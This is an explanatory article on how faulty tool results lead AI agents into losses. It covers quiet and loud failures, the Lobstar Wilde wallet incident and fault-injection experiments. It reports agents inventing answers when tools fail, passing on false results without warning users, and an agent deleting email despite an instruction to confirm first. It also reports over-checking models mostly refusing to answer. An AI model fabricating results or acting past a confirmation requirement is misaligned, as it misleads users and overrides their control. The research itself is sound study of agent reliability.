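# Unreliable tool calls in AI agents: how faulty pricing and fraud-detection tools cause losses

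## How an agent uses tools and how a tool call fails

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task by taking actions and checking the results. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other software, called tools, to look up a kettle's current price or change it. A tool might be a price service, a database or a payment system. A *tool call* is a request the agent sends to a tool, together with the result it gets back.

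A model can reason correctly and still set the wrong price if a price service returns the wrong figure. If a fraud check returns nothing, the agent must approve or hold the payment without knowing which is right. Such failures predate language models, and several of the documented losses come from ordinary pricing software and banks' monitoring systems that broke in much the same ways.

### The loop

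Suppose a shop sells a kettle that costs it $30. The shop tells its agent to keep the price one dollar below the main competitor's and gives it two tools, one that looks up the competitor's price and one that sets the shop's own.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the steps in its documentation page *How tool use works*. The shop's program sends the model the instruction and a description of each tool and its inputs. The model replies with a structured request that names the lookup tool and gives the kettle's product code as its argument. The model cannot run anything itself, so the shop's program carries out the lookup and adds the result, $44, to the conversation. The program then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which requests that the price be set to $43 and ends the task once the confirmation arrives. A longer job repeats this cycle many times.

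The model receives the tool's description and its result, but not the code that produces the result. A lookup tool that reads a month-old copy of a competitor's catalogue can therefore look the same to the model as one that checks the live page.

The lookup is a *read call*, which fetches information and changes nothing. Setting the price, issuing a refund and sending a payment are *write calls*. A bad read costs the shop nothing until the agent acts on it with a write. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single tool can make both kinds of call. For example, the same messaging tool may read the latest message or send a new one.

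The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. A program should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

### Wrong calls, loud failures and quiet failures

A tool call can fail because the agent asks for the wrong thing, the tool returns an error, or the tool returns a faulty result that looks fine.

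The agent itself can pick the wrong tool or send the wrong arguments, such as the product code of a two-kettle pack. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of published tests, describes a test in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing argument instead of asking the user. The software between the model and the tool can also garble a correct request. Part of this software is the parser, which extracts the request from the model's output. Engineers at the software company Red Hat describe a case in which the parser expects a field labelled "arguments" but receives one labelled "parameters". The parser may then pass on empty or wrong values, and the tool runs anyway. The engineers give no figures for how often this happens.

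Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to identify the earliest fault in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault began in a tool interface or an outside system in only 8 runs. In 40 it was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 25 an agent had made up a fact or a result. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks in closed test environments, so a shop that depends on an unreliable price feed could see a very different mix of faults.

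A *loud failure* comes with an error message or a timeout. In *Errors*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for programmers, a tool error is an ordinary result with a failure flag and text for the model to read. In one example, the model requests a note that does not exist, the error text lists the notes that do, and the model tries again with one of those. The wording matters because the model has no other information about what went wrong. Recovery also depends on the surrounding software. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent toolkit retries a failed tool up to three times, while OpenAI's toolkit turns the error into a message to the model.

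Even an explicit error message can leave the cause of a failure unclear. "Product not found" may mean that the price service has lost a record, or that the agent sent a code that never existed. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of agent failure, drawn from 55 earlier studies. It separates planning from execution because a failure that appears during execution can be caused by a mistake in the plan.

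In a *quiet failure* the call appears to succeed but the result is wrong, incomplete or out of date. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, produced such failures on purpose by returning values of the right type and shape with altered content, for example a number moved by 20 to 60 percent. A downward shift of that size would put the $44 kettle between $17.60 and $35.20. The false price has the same format as a real clearance price, so the agent would have to recognize that the number itself is suspicious.

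*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that the people or systems using an agent's output can recover if the agent honestly reports that the data is unavailable, but not if it invents an answer.

### Late answers

Delay can produce either kind of failure. Zhai and colleagues put a typical web search at 0.7 to 2 seconds and a weather lookup at about 0.2 seconds. If the price service takes longer than the agent's time limit, the agent gets a timeout, which is a loud failure. If the call only reads data, the agent can simply retry it.

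A timeout on a write call is harder to handle, because the tool may have carried out the request before the reply was lost. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which a plain retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Setting a kettle's price to $43 twice is harmless, but sending a refund twice pays the customer too much. Engineers prevent such duplicates with idempotency keys, which are unique labels that let the receiving system recognise a repeated request.

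A tool can reply promptly with an old value that looks current, because many services answer from a cache, a stored copy that they refresh from time to time. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) measured this problem with a simulated company whose software licences, staff records and prices changed from day to day. It counted a "freshness error" when an agent's answer was wrong at the time of the question but had been right when the system last fetched the data. With a cache built 28 days earlier, switching off scheduled refreshes raised the count from 4 to 45 in 180 questions. With a one-day-old cache, the count was 7 with or without them.

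With refreshes on, prices accounted for 14 of the 15 freshness errors across three runs. The system refreshed prices every seven days and contract terms every thirty, yet contract terms caused only one error because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by how fast the data changes. Their result comes from one model and synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. A weekly refresh is often enough for a competitor that reprices twice a year but far too slow for one that reprices every hour.

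### From a bad result to a loss

*Propagation* occurs when a bad result carries over into later reasoning, later calls and finally an action that causes a loss. Suppose the lookup tool returns $24, last month's clearance price, and the agent accepts it without retrying the call or flagging the result (silent ingestion). The agent then decides on $23 and makes the write call, and customers buy kettles for $7 less than the shop paid for them.

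The shop can break this chain at several points. Before the agent accepts the result, the shop can check the result's age or compare it with yesterday's price, and a circuit breaker can stop calls to a tool that keeps failing. When the agent decides on a price, a rule can send any large change to a person. When the agent makes the write call, a price floor (a minimum enforced outside the pricing tool) can reject $23 for a kettle that cost $30. After the write, staff can still catch the orders before dispatch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places controls at similar points: checks on inputs, checks of the plan against fixed constraints, permission gates on actions and anomaly detection afterwards.

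A check at the write call works regardless of what caused the bad price, whether the agent sent the wrong product code or the feed was stale. But it catches only the errors its rule covers. A price floor of $30 won't stop a kettle from selling at $31 when it could have sold for $43.

Relying on the agent to catch the error itself seems unwise, at least judging by the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Even when an agent or a checker flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. The agent usually changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief. The sample includes only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often contradicting evidence prevents failure.

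### Reliability over many steps

If a task takes N steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61% of the time. The success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues treat this formula only as a baseline, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

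Tool calls often don't fail independently. For example, a price feed might be down 1% of the time, in long outages, and perfect otherwise, so it is right 99% of the time on average. If a task makes fifty calls within a few minutes, it will get fifty correct answers about 99% of the time, compared with 61% if each call failed independently. In the remaining tasks, almost all the calls fail.

An agent can also do worse than the formula predicts when one error makes the next more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length, and a p^N curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which a constant p cannot produce. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these accuracy levels are a poor guide to how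 current agents perform.

Recovering from errors makes a run less likely to fail, and it can matter more than the error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with calculations that use chosen rather than measured rates. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive.

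Compounding hardly matters for the kettle because one price update takes only two calls. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, both succeed about 98% of the time (0.99 squared). The shop's risk comes from making thousands of such updates.

### What a failure costs

A first estimate of the money lost is plain arithmetic:

loss = (decisions per hour × share wrong × average loss per wrong decision × exposure time) − amount recovered

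*Decisions per hour* counts the actions that commit the shop to something, which here are price changes. The *share wrong* is lower than the tool's error rate if some bad results get caught. For example, if 10% of lookups return a bad price and half of those lead to a wrong price change, the share wrong is 5%. It should be measured during the incident, because a broken feed can raise it from almost zero to almost 100% at once. The *average loss per wrong decision* depends on whether the sale price is compared with the item's cost or its intended price. A kettle that cost $30 and was meant to sell for $43 loses $7 by the first measure and $20 by the second if it sells for $23, although some buyers would not have bought it at $43. *Exposure time* runs from the first wrong action until the actions stop, and quiet failures tend to make it longer because no error message alerts anyone.

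Suppose the shop makes 200 price changes an hour and 5% of them are wrong. Over three hours of exposure, that produces 30 wrong prices. If the shop loses $12 on each, the total loss is $360, or $260 if it recovers $100 by cancelling orders before dispatch.

The formula implies that loss is proportional to time, which understates the loss from wrong prices because each one keeps losing money until someone corrects it. Suppose each wrong price loses $8 for every hour it goes uncorrected. Over three hours, the average wrong price lasts an hour and a half and loses $12, as before. Over six hours, there are twice as many wrong prices and each lasts twice as long on average, so the total loss is $1,440, four times as much. The growth slows once every product the fault can affect has a wrong price.

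Recovery is limited because resetting the agent to an earlier state does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. As Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent". A shop may be able to cancel an order, but a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

Goods sold too cheaply, refunds paid twice and money sent to a fraudster are all *direct financial losses*. *Operational loss* is the harm caused by disruption, such as held payments, staff time and cancelled orders. Reducing one kind of loss can increase the other. Cancelling the kettle orders, for example, cuts the direct loss but leaves the shop with refunds to process and angry customers to answer. If a fraud check wrongly holds 2,000 genuine payments, there may be no loss to fraud, but staff need 200 hours to review them at six minutes each, and the customers' own bills go unpaid in the meantime.

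## An agent that gave away its holdings after a tool error, February 2026

On the weekend of 21 and 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent its entire holding, about 52 million tokens. The fullest account is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* by the agent's developer, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash. Pash first suspected that someone had attacked or tricked the agent, but concluded that it had made the mistake by itself after a crash. His post quotes the error message but includes no logs of the agent's tool calls, so parts of the story rest on his word.

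Pash built the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. He gave it an account on X, access to trading services and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to turn the money into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes.

Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. They also set the wallet to receive fees from trades of the token. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged from it on X.

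### The tool error

Pash woke up to find the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. When he messaged it, he got an error: the name of a tool in one of the conversation's messages "should have at most 200 characters".

One tool call saved in this conversation had a name that was too long, and the company serving the model rejects any request that contains such a name. Since every request includes the whole conversation, that entry blocked all later requests. Unlike an ordinary tool error, this one stopped requests before the model received them.

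Pash doesn't know how the tool name became so long, but OpenClaw's code suggests that the call's arguments may have run into it. In release notes dated 23 February, OpenClaw (2026) describes a fix for malformed tool names that "poison sessions" by making the provider reject one request after another. The code change, OpenClaw's *Agents*, includes a test in which the name also contains both a marker that opens the arguments and the start of a command. With this kind of error, a long command produces a long name. The new code discards any call whose name exceeds 64 characters, contains unusual characters or, where a list of permitted tools is supplied, isn't on that list. Pash says that he was running an older version and that a recent update had fixed his problem. He doesn't say which update, so this is probably the fix he means, but that is unconfirmed.

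### Why the agent lost its record

When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, OpenClaw prompts the model to write anything important to files on disk, then has it summarise the older messages, a step called compaction. Pash tried to run compaction by hand and got the same error, because writing the summary also requires a request to the model. The prompt to save notes had never run, because the conversation broke before it got near the limit.

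Pash therefore started a new session. The agent kept its files on disk, including its personality and long-term notes, but lost the old conversation, which contained every balance it had checked.

The agent could no longer continue the old conversation, but it could still read the transcripts as text, and Pash told it to catch up that way. It relearned its habit of giving tokens to beggars but missed the 52 million tokens already in its wallet. Pash writes that this fact existed only in the crashed conversation, which seems inconsistent with his statement that the agent read the old transcripts. Perhaps it read only some of them, or the gift didn't stand out. The agent could have checked the balance with a single read call before it bought anything.

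### A correct balance, wrongly understood

An X user called "treasure David" then told the agent that his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, read its wallet balance and sent all of it.

The balance tool worked correctly, since the wallet really did hold about 52 million tokens. The agent's mistake was to treat that number as the size of its purchase. The right calculation was:

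tokens bought = balance after purchase − balance before purchase

The agent had no record of its earlier balance and acted as if it had been zero. Comparing the result with the purchase price would have revealed the mistake, because getting 52 million tokens for $300 implies a price of about $0.000006 each, and press valuations of the holding imply a price roughly 800 to 1,500 times higher. Checking the result's age or format would not have helped, because the result was current and accurate.

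Pash's summary of the incident as a $450,000 loss caused by a 200-character limit on a tool name puts too much blame on the tool error. The crash led to the restart, but a planned restart would have left the agent just as unaware of its holdings.

Some press reports described a misplaced decimal point instead. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* put the intended gift at 52,439 tokens and the actual one at 52.4 million.

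The evidence favours Pash's explanation. The agent sent exactly what the wallet held, as it would have if he is right, whereas a decimal error would have matched the balance only by coincidence. The 52,439 figure also fits poorly with Cryptoast's prices. It valued the whole transfer at $250,000, which makes 52,439 tokens worth about $250, but it put 4 SOL at about $300. Someone may have got the figure by dividing the amount sent by a thousand. These prices are too rough to rule out a decimal error, but the evidence for one in both reports is much weaker than Pash's sequence of events.

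A third explanation is that the agent misread the request, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an incident record with AI-generated text. But the agent bought about the right amount, so it seems to have understood the request well enough.

SolanaFloor notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the agent's wallet did profit from the attention. The blockchain records the purchase and the transfer but not what the agent concluded between them, so outsiders can't tell from public data whether the transfer was a stunt.

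### How much the tokens were worth

Pash puts the loss at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor says the tokens were worth about $441,000 at the time. ForkLog, Sikder and Cryptoast all give about $250,000. The lower figure is probably closer to the value at transfer. The agent wrote in a post about the mistake that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars, and Cryptoast attributes the higher figure to a later rise in the token's price.

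All of these are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest market price. A large sale brings in less than that because it uses up the best offers first and pushes the price down. The recipient reportedly sold within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, which is 16% of the lower paper value and 9% of the higher one. SolanaFloor says he sold everything, while Cryptoast says he sold only part.

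The $40,000 is a low estimate of what Pash gave up, because a patient seller would probably have got more. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in the token within 24 hours, although the incident presumably attracted much of that. At purchase cost, the loss was only $300, because the wallet had paid that for some of the tokens and received the rest as a gift.

The wallet also ended the weekend with more than $300,000, largely from trading fees. A business that accidentally overpays a customer can't expect to recover the money through publicity.

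### Which safeguard would have stopped it

Preventing the crash would have helped, and OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* describes how the program now repairs saved conversations before sending them to a model. This repair protects the agent only from this kind of crash, not from a planned restart or a misunderstood balance.

A limit on the size of each transfer would have been the most dependable single safeguard. The agent's usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so a $1,000 limit would have allowed them and blocked this one. It would have worked even though the agent had lost its record and misread the balance, and even if nobody was watching. The limit must be enforced outside the agent, for example in the software that signs transfers with the wallet's secret key, because a written instruction to the model, such as Pash's to make no mistakes, cannot block a transfer.

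The limit also needs the right unit. A cap on SOL wouldn't have covered LOBSTAR. A dollar cap requires a current price, which comes from another tool that can fail. A cap of 200,000 LOBSTAR tokens would avoid that problem, and at the $250,000 valuation it would have allowed gifts of up to about $950, but someone would have to adjust it as the price moved.

An agent can still empty a wallet through many small transfers, so a limit on the running total is useful too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) includes rules of both kinds, which a program can check against an agent's recorded tool calls. It also includes a rule that restricts payments to approved recipients, which would have stopped this transfer but also the agent's gifts to strangers.

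*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gives some support for checking transfers at the signing step. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model as operators of a wallet on a test blockchain. In one task, both models proposed a deposit to a planted fake service for moving tokens between blockchains. The signing check blocked the deposit, as did a simple list of approved addresses. In a scripted version of the attack, two checkers that relied on a language model's judgement allowed it. This was a single task involving deception rather than a misread balance, but it shows that a fixed rule can stop a payment that language models would approve.

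The agent could also have avoided the mistake by reading its balance before the purchase, and Pash mentions checking it both before and after a transaction. But the agent would still have had to subtract one balance from the other. It would be safer for the purchase tool to do the subtraction and return the number of tokens bought. That change would fix only this confusion and would not catch a real decimal error.

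A ledger kept outside the conversation would have survived the restart. According to OpenClaw's *Memory*, the model only "remembers" what the agent has written to disk. Pash says the agent never wrote down the gift of tokens because it didn't seem like the kind of fact to record. Even a note in the agent's daily log might not have helped, because a new session reads only the logs for that day and the day before. Wallet software that automatically recorded every incoming token would solve this, provided the agent checked the record before sending anything. In VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, an OpenClaw maintainer warns that prompts don't enforce behavior, so instructing the agent to check might not be enough.

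Human approval would have worked if Pash had seen the amount of LOBSTAR and its value before the transfer went out. A request that said only "send LOBSTAR to treasure David" would have looked like all the earlier gifts. The software must also enforce the approval. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began mass-deleting her email anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Asking Pash to approve every $300 gift would have defeated the purpose of an autonomous agent, so approval makes sense only for transfers above some amount.

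### Why prevention was the only control

No one could reverse the transfer once the Solana network had confirmed it, so only the recipient could return the tokens. He had no obligation to the agent that would make him do so quickly, if at all. Once he had sold them, he would have had to buy them back first.

Faster detection reduces the loss from a wrong price in a shop, but here a single write call caused the entire loss, and an alarm one second after the transfer would have saved nothing. A useful control would have had to act before the wallet signed the transfer, by blocking it or holding it long enough for someone to cancel it.

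Compensation can shift a loss to someone else, but it doesn't recover the tokens. In the system that Hua and colleagues propose, the company providing an agent deposits money in advance, and a user receives a fixed payout if the agent breaks one of the promised rules. Pash was both the provider and the user, so he would have been paying himself.

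## Whether agents notice a failed tool: an experiment with 1,920 trials

Lobstar Wilde's balance tool returned the right number, but the agent misread it. When a tool returns a wrong number, the agent can catch the error. To measure how often agents do this, researchers make tools fail on purpose, a method called *fault injection*.

An early study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each problem came with a wrong calculator result, which had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best without a calculator.

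Models did better when Sun and colleagues gave them a short warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked them to verify its output. With step-by-step reasoning used both with and without the warning, GPT-3.5 rose from 46% to 81% correct and Command-R+ from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, rose from 86% to 89%.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answers, half of which were right. GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly without a warning. Warnings pushed the smaller models towards rejecting everything, including many correct answers.

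A model can redo arithmetic by itself, but it can't work out a competitor's current price. People also don't normally stop an agent mid-job to ask it to judge the last result.

### One fault per trial

Kraishan tested this harder situation in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The agents worked on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, with simulated systems for trading, travel booking, messaging and other jobs. In a typical task, a user makes five requests in sequence. The simulated systems record their state, so Kraishan could see what each agent had changed by the end.

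A trial contained at most one fault, usually early in the task. The test software could cause a loud failure by making a call time out, reporting that a tool no longer existed, or rejecting a call as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. It could also cause a quiet failure by changing a number in the result by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list, or replacing a field. A fifth set of trials had no fault.

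Kraishan used three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. In each pair, one is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, and the other responds directly. Each model attempted every task twice in each of the five conditions, for 240 trials per model and 1,440 across all six. Another 480 trials tested a changed prompt. In 226 of the 1,920 trials the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the tool that was due to fail, so the analysis covers the other 1,694.

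A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and what the agent said next, but not whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan coded 92 of the same trials by hand and reached the same judgment on 86% of them.

### What the agents noticed

| What happened to the call | Agent treated the result as a problem | End state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
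|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call worked normally.

The no-fault figure is needed to interpret the other two, because an agent that complained about every result would score 100% on both kinds of failure without being able to tell good results from bad. For a rough correction, assume that 26.8% of agents would have complained whatever the tool returned. Among the rest, the share alerted by a quiet failure is

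(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

and the same calculation for loud failures gives 88%. On this reading, agents missed more than half of the quiet failures that they wouldn't have flagged by accident.

It isn't clear why the no-fault figure is so high. The simulated systems produce genuine errors, such as failed logins, but Kraishan excluded trials from this figure if the call in question had returned one. Some agents may have been commenting on an earlier error, and the judge probably made some mistakes.

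False alarms at this rate would make an agent's flags hard to use. If 1% of the shop's price lookups returned a wrong price without an error message, 10,000 lookups would include 100 wrong prices. An agent with these rates would flag 59 of them and about 2,650 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Agents noticed the three loud failures at almost the same rate, even though each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message rather than to the content of the result. Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud and quiet failures, since timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at the same step. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for how often agents noticed quiet failures runs from 46% to 71%.

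To notice a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example a fuel reading with the size of the tank. But a competitor's kettle price that falls from $44 to $30 may not contradict anything the agent has seen.

### Whether the task still came out right

Kraishan counts a trial as recovered if every recorded field of the simulated system ends up the same as in a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Comparing it with the correct solution instead would make a weak model look fragile just because it couldn't do the task. However, a trial can count as recovered with a wrong result if the fault-free run was also wrong.

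Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can take different routes through the same task. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for Claude without thinking and 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model. Runs with a harmless fault should therefore end in the same state as fault-free runs about 63% of the time. The rate for timeouts was 59.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the remaining 40% should not be read as a failure rate.

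Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan's explanation is that retrying cannot bring back a lost tool, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the set-up, in which later calls behave normally. If the tool did come back, some agents may have failed because they relied on the error message and never tried again.

Kraishan also limited each trial to 15 tool calls, and 27% of all trials reached that limit, as did 23% of trials without a fault. Some agents might have recovered with more calls, particularly after a missing tool or a renamed parameter, which required the most extra steps.

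The 60.4% recovery rate for corrupted values could include trials in which the agent passed on a wrong number, because the corruption changed only what the agent read. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent for the competitor's price, the lookup returns $30 instead of $44, and the agent reports $30. The trial would count as recovered because nothing in the shop's systems has changed. If the owner then cuts the kettle's price to $29, which is less than it cost, the test wouldn't record the loss. An agent that sets prices itself would enter the wrong price into the system, so it could do considerably worse than 60.4%.

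Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and in 55.7% when they didn't. This comparison is misleading because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice and also did little damage to the end state. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. This link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

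Some agents kept calling the same tool after a fault. They called it at least three times in a row in 12.5% of trials with a missing tool and 22.2% of trials with a corrupted value, usually with changed arguments. Repeating a price lookup only wastes time, but repeating a refund could send several payments of different amounts. An idempotency key might not prevent this, because the receiving system could treat each call as a new request.

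### Reasoning models

In matched trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem less often than the models they were paired with (by 9.3 percentage points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points). Both groups recovered at about the same rate.

Much of this comes from Qwen3, where the reasoning model noticed the failed tool 16.6 percentage points less often. The difference for Claude was 6.2 points and was statistically significant in only one of Kraishan's two analyses. The 4-point difference for DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

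The reasoning models may also have noticed more than they said. Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a problem but didn't mention it counts as not noticing. Findings in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) make this plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues corrupted the results of web searches, calculations and summaries, then read the models' reasoning. When two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the wrong result of a calculation as their answer, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases. Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

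Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning made Qwen3 models less likely to repeat a corrupted result. For the larger model, the rate in web searches fell from 75.7% to 57.7%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly reports that agents invented more answers when they worked without written reasoning. Kraishan's result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less careful. It is better evidence that a shop can't rely on an agent's comments to learn what the model has detected.

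### Asking the agent to check

Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points without thinking and 2.5 points with it, both well within chance, and detection of quiet failures fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective when the agent is carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had only a single result to judge. The two experiments also used different prompts. Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so even the agents without the extra line had some warning.

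More detailed instructions have done better in some tests. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told agents to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report if no tool could complete a step. When a quiet fault affected only one call, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 7% to 43% with these instructions, still well below its 71% without faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Many of the corrupted results were absurd, such as physically impossible values, so a capable model could find them if it looked. A kettle price that is 30% too low is much harder to spot.

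When Yang and colleagues asked six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of wrong calculations the models repeated fell from 40% to 30%. The share of false search results they repeated fell less, from 75% to 70%.

Instructions help less when nothing in the result looks wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on counting records in a database that returned plausible but wrong answers, often because it had ignored part of the query. Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 72.3%, averaged over seven open-weight models.

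Extra queries can expose this fault. In a shop's catalogue, the number of red kettles plus the number that aren't red must equal the total. If the database ignores the colour, the two counts won't add up to the total. Dip and colleagues told three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, to run this kind of check themselves. The models then gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of the runs with faults, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

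### Quiet failures in real services

Kraishan's tasks all ran in simulated systems from one benchmark, and the test software created the faults. Real tools also fail quietly when no one introduces a fault. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biology tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects agents to scientific databases. They confirmed 91 quiet failures in 198 test cases without altering any results.

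Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the software that adapts those interfaces for an agent. AMPSphere, a database of molecules that may kill microbes, shows on its website how likely each one is to do so. Its programming interface leaves those figures out, and the agent gets no indication that they exist. The auditors also saw a pattern like Kraishan's but didn't quantify it. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often not about less obvious ones, such as a list that had been cut short.

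The auditors built their tests around suspected problems, so the 91 cases aren't a failure rate. They also defined failure broadly, counting features that a database's website offers but its programming interface lacks.

Many silent failures begin with a small mistake in the request. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they wrote the range as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 people. When they used the more natural "51-200", it ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, with no error message.

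Across 27 companies' services, Li and colleagues found that whether a faulty request failed quietly depended on how the provider had documented the accepted values. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed quietly, compared with none of 111 when the rule was in a form that software could check. Almost all of those 111 errors came from a checking program in front of the services. Monid, the company that runs the program, is affiliated with the researchers, who disclose the connection.

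Public research databases have the same weakness. When Dip and colleagues misnamed a filter, 10 of 15 services ignored it and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned a count of 2.9 million records instead of 4,225.

Agents did badly when they met such failures in live services. In Li and colleagues' tests, 94 runs ended with an empty result because the agent had used a term the service didn't recognise. The agent tried another term in 11 of these runs (12%), without finding one that worked. That share is far below Kraishan's 58.8%, but it counts only runs in which the agent tried again, and an empty result can be a correct answer.

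### Newer models

The models Kraishan tested are weaker than the best of late 2026, so the 58.8% can't be taken as a current detection rate. Tests of somewhat newer models suggest that improvements haven't eliminated the problem. Yang and colleagues gave plausible false search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each repeated them roughly half the time. The models did so in 33% to 40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

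In Dip and colleagues' counting test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.6% of the fault-free tasks correctly but gave a wrong count in 89.4% of the runs with a quiet fault, compared with an average of 74.0% for the seven open models. The wrong counts looked normal, so Sol's greater skill at the task gave it no obvious way to recognise them.

Sol did make better use of evidence than the open models when it had some. When a separate program warned that a count had failed a consistency check, Sol's wrong answers fell to 11.3%, while the open models were still wrong 70.1% of the time. However, the warnings also lowered Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks to 77.8%.

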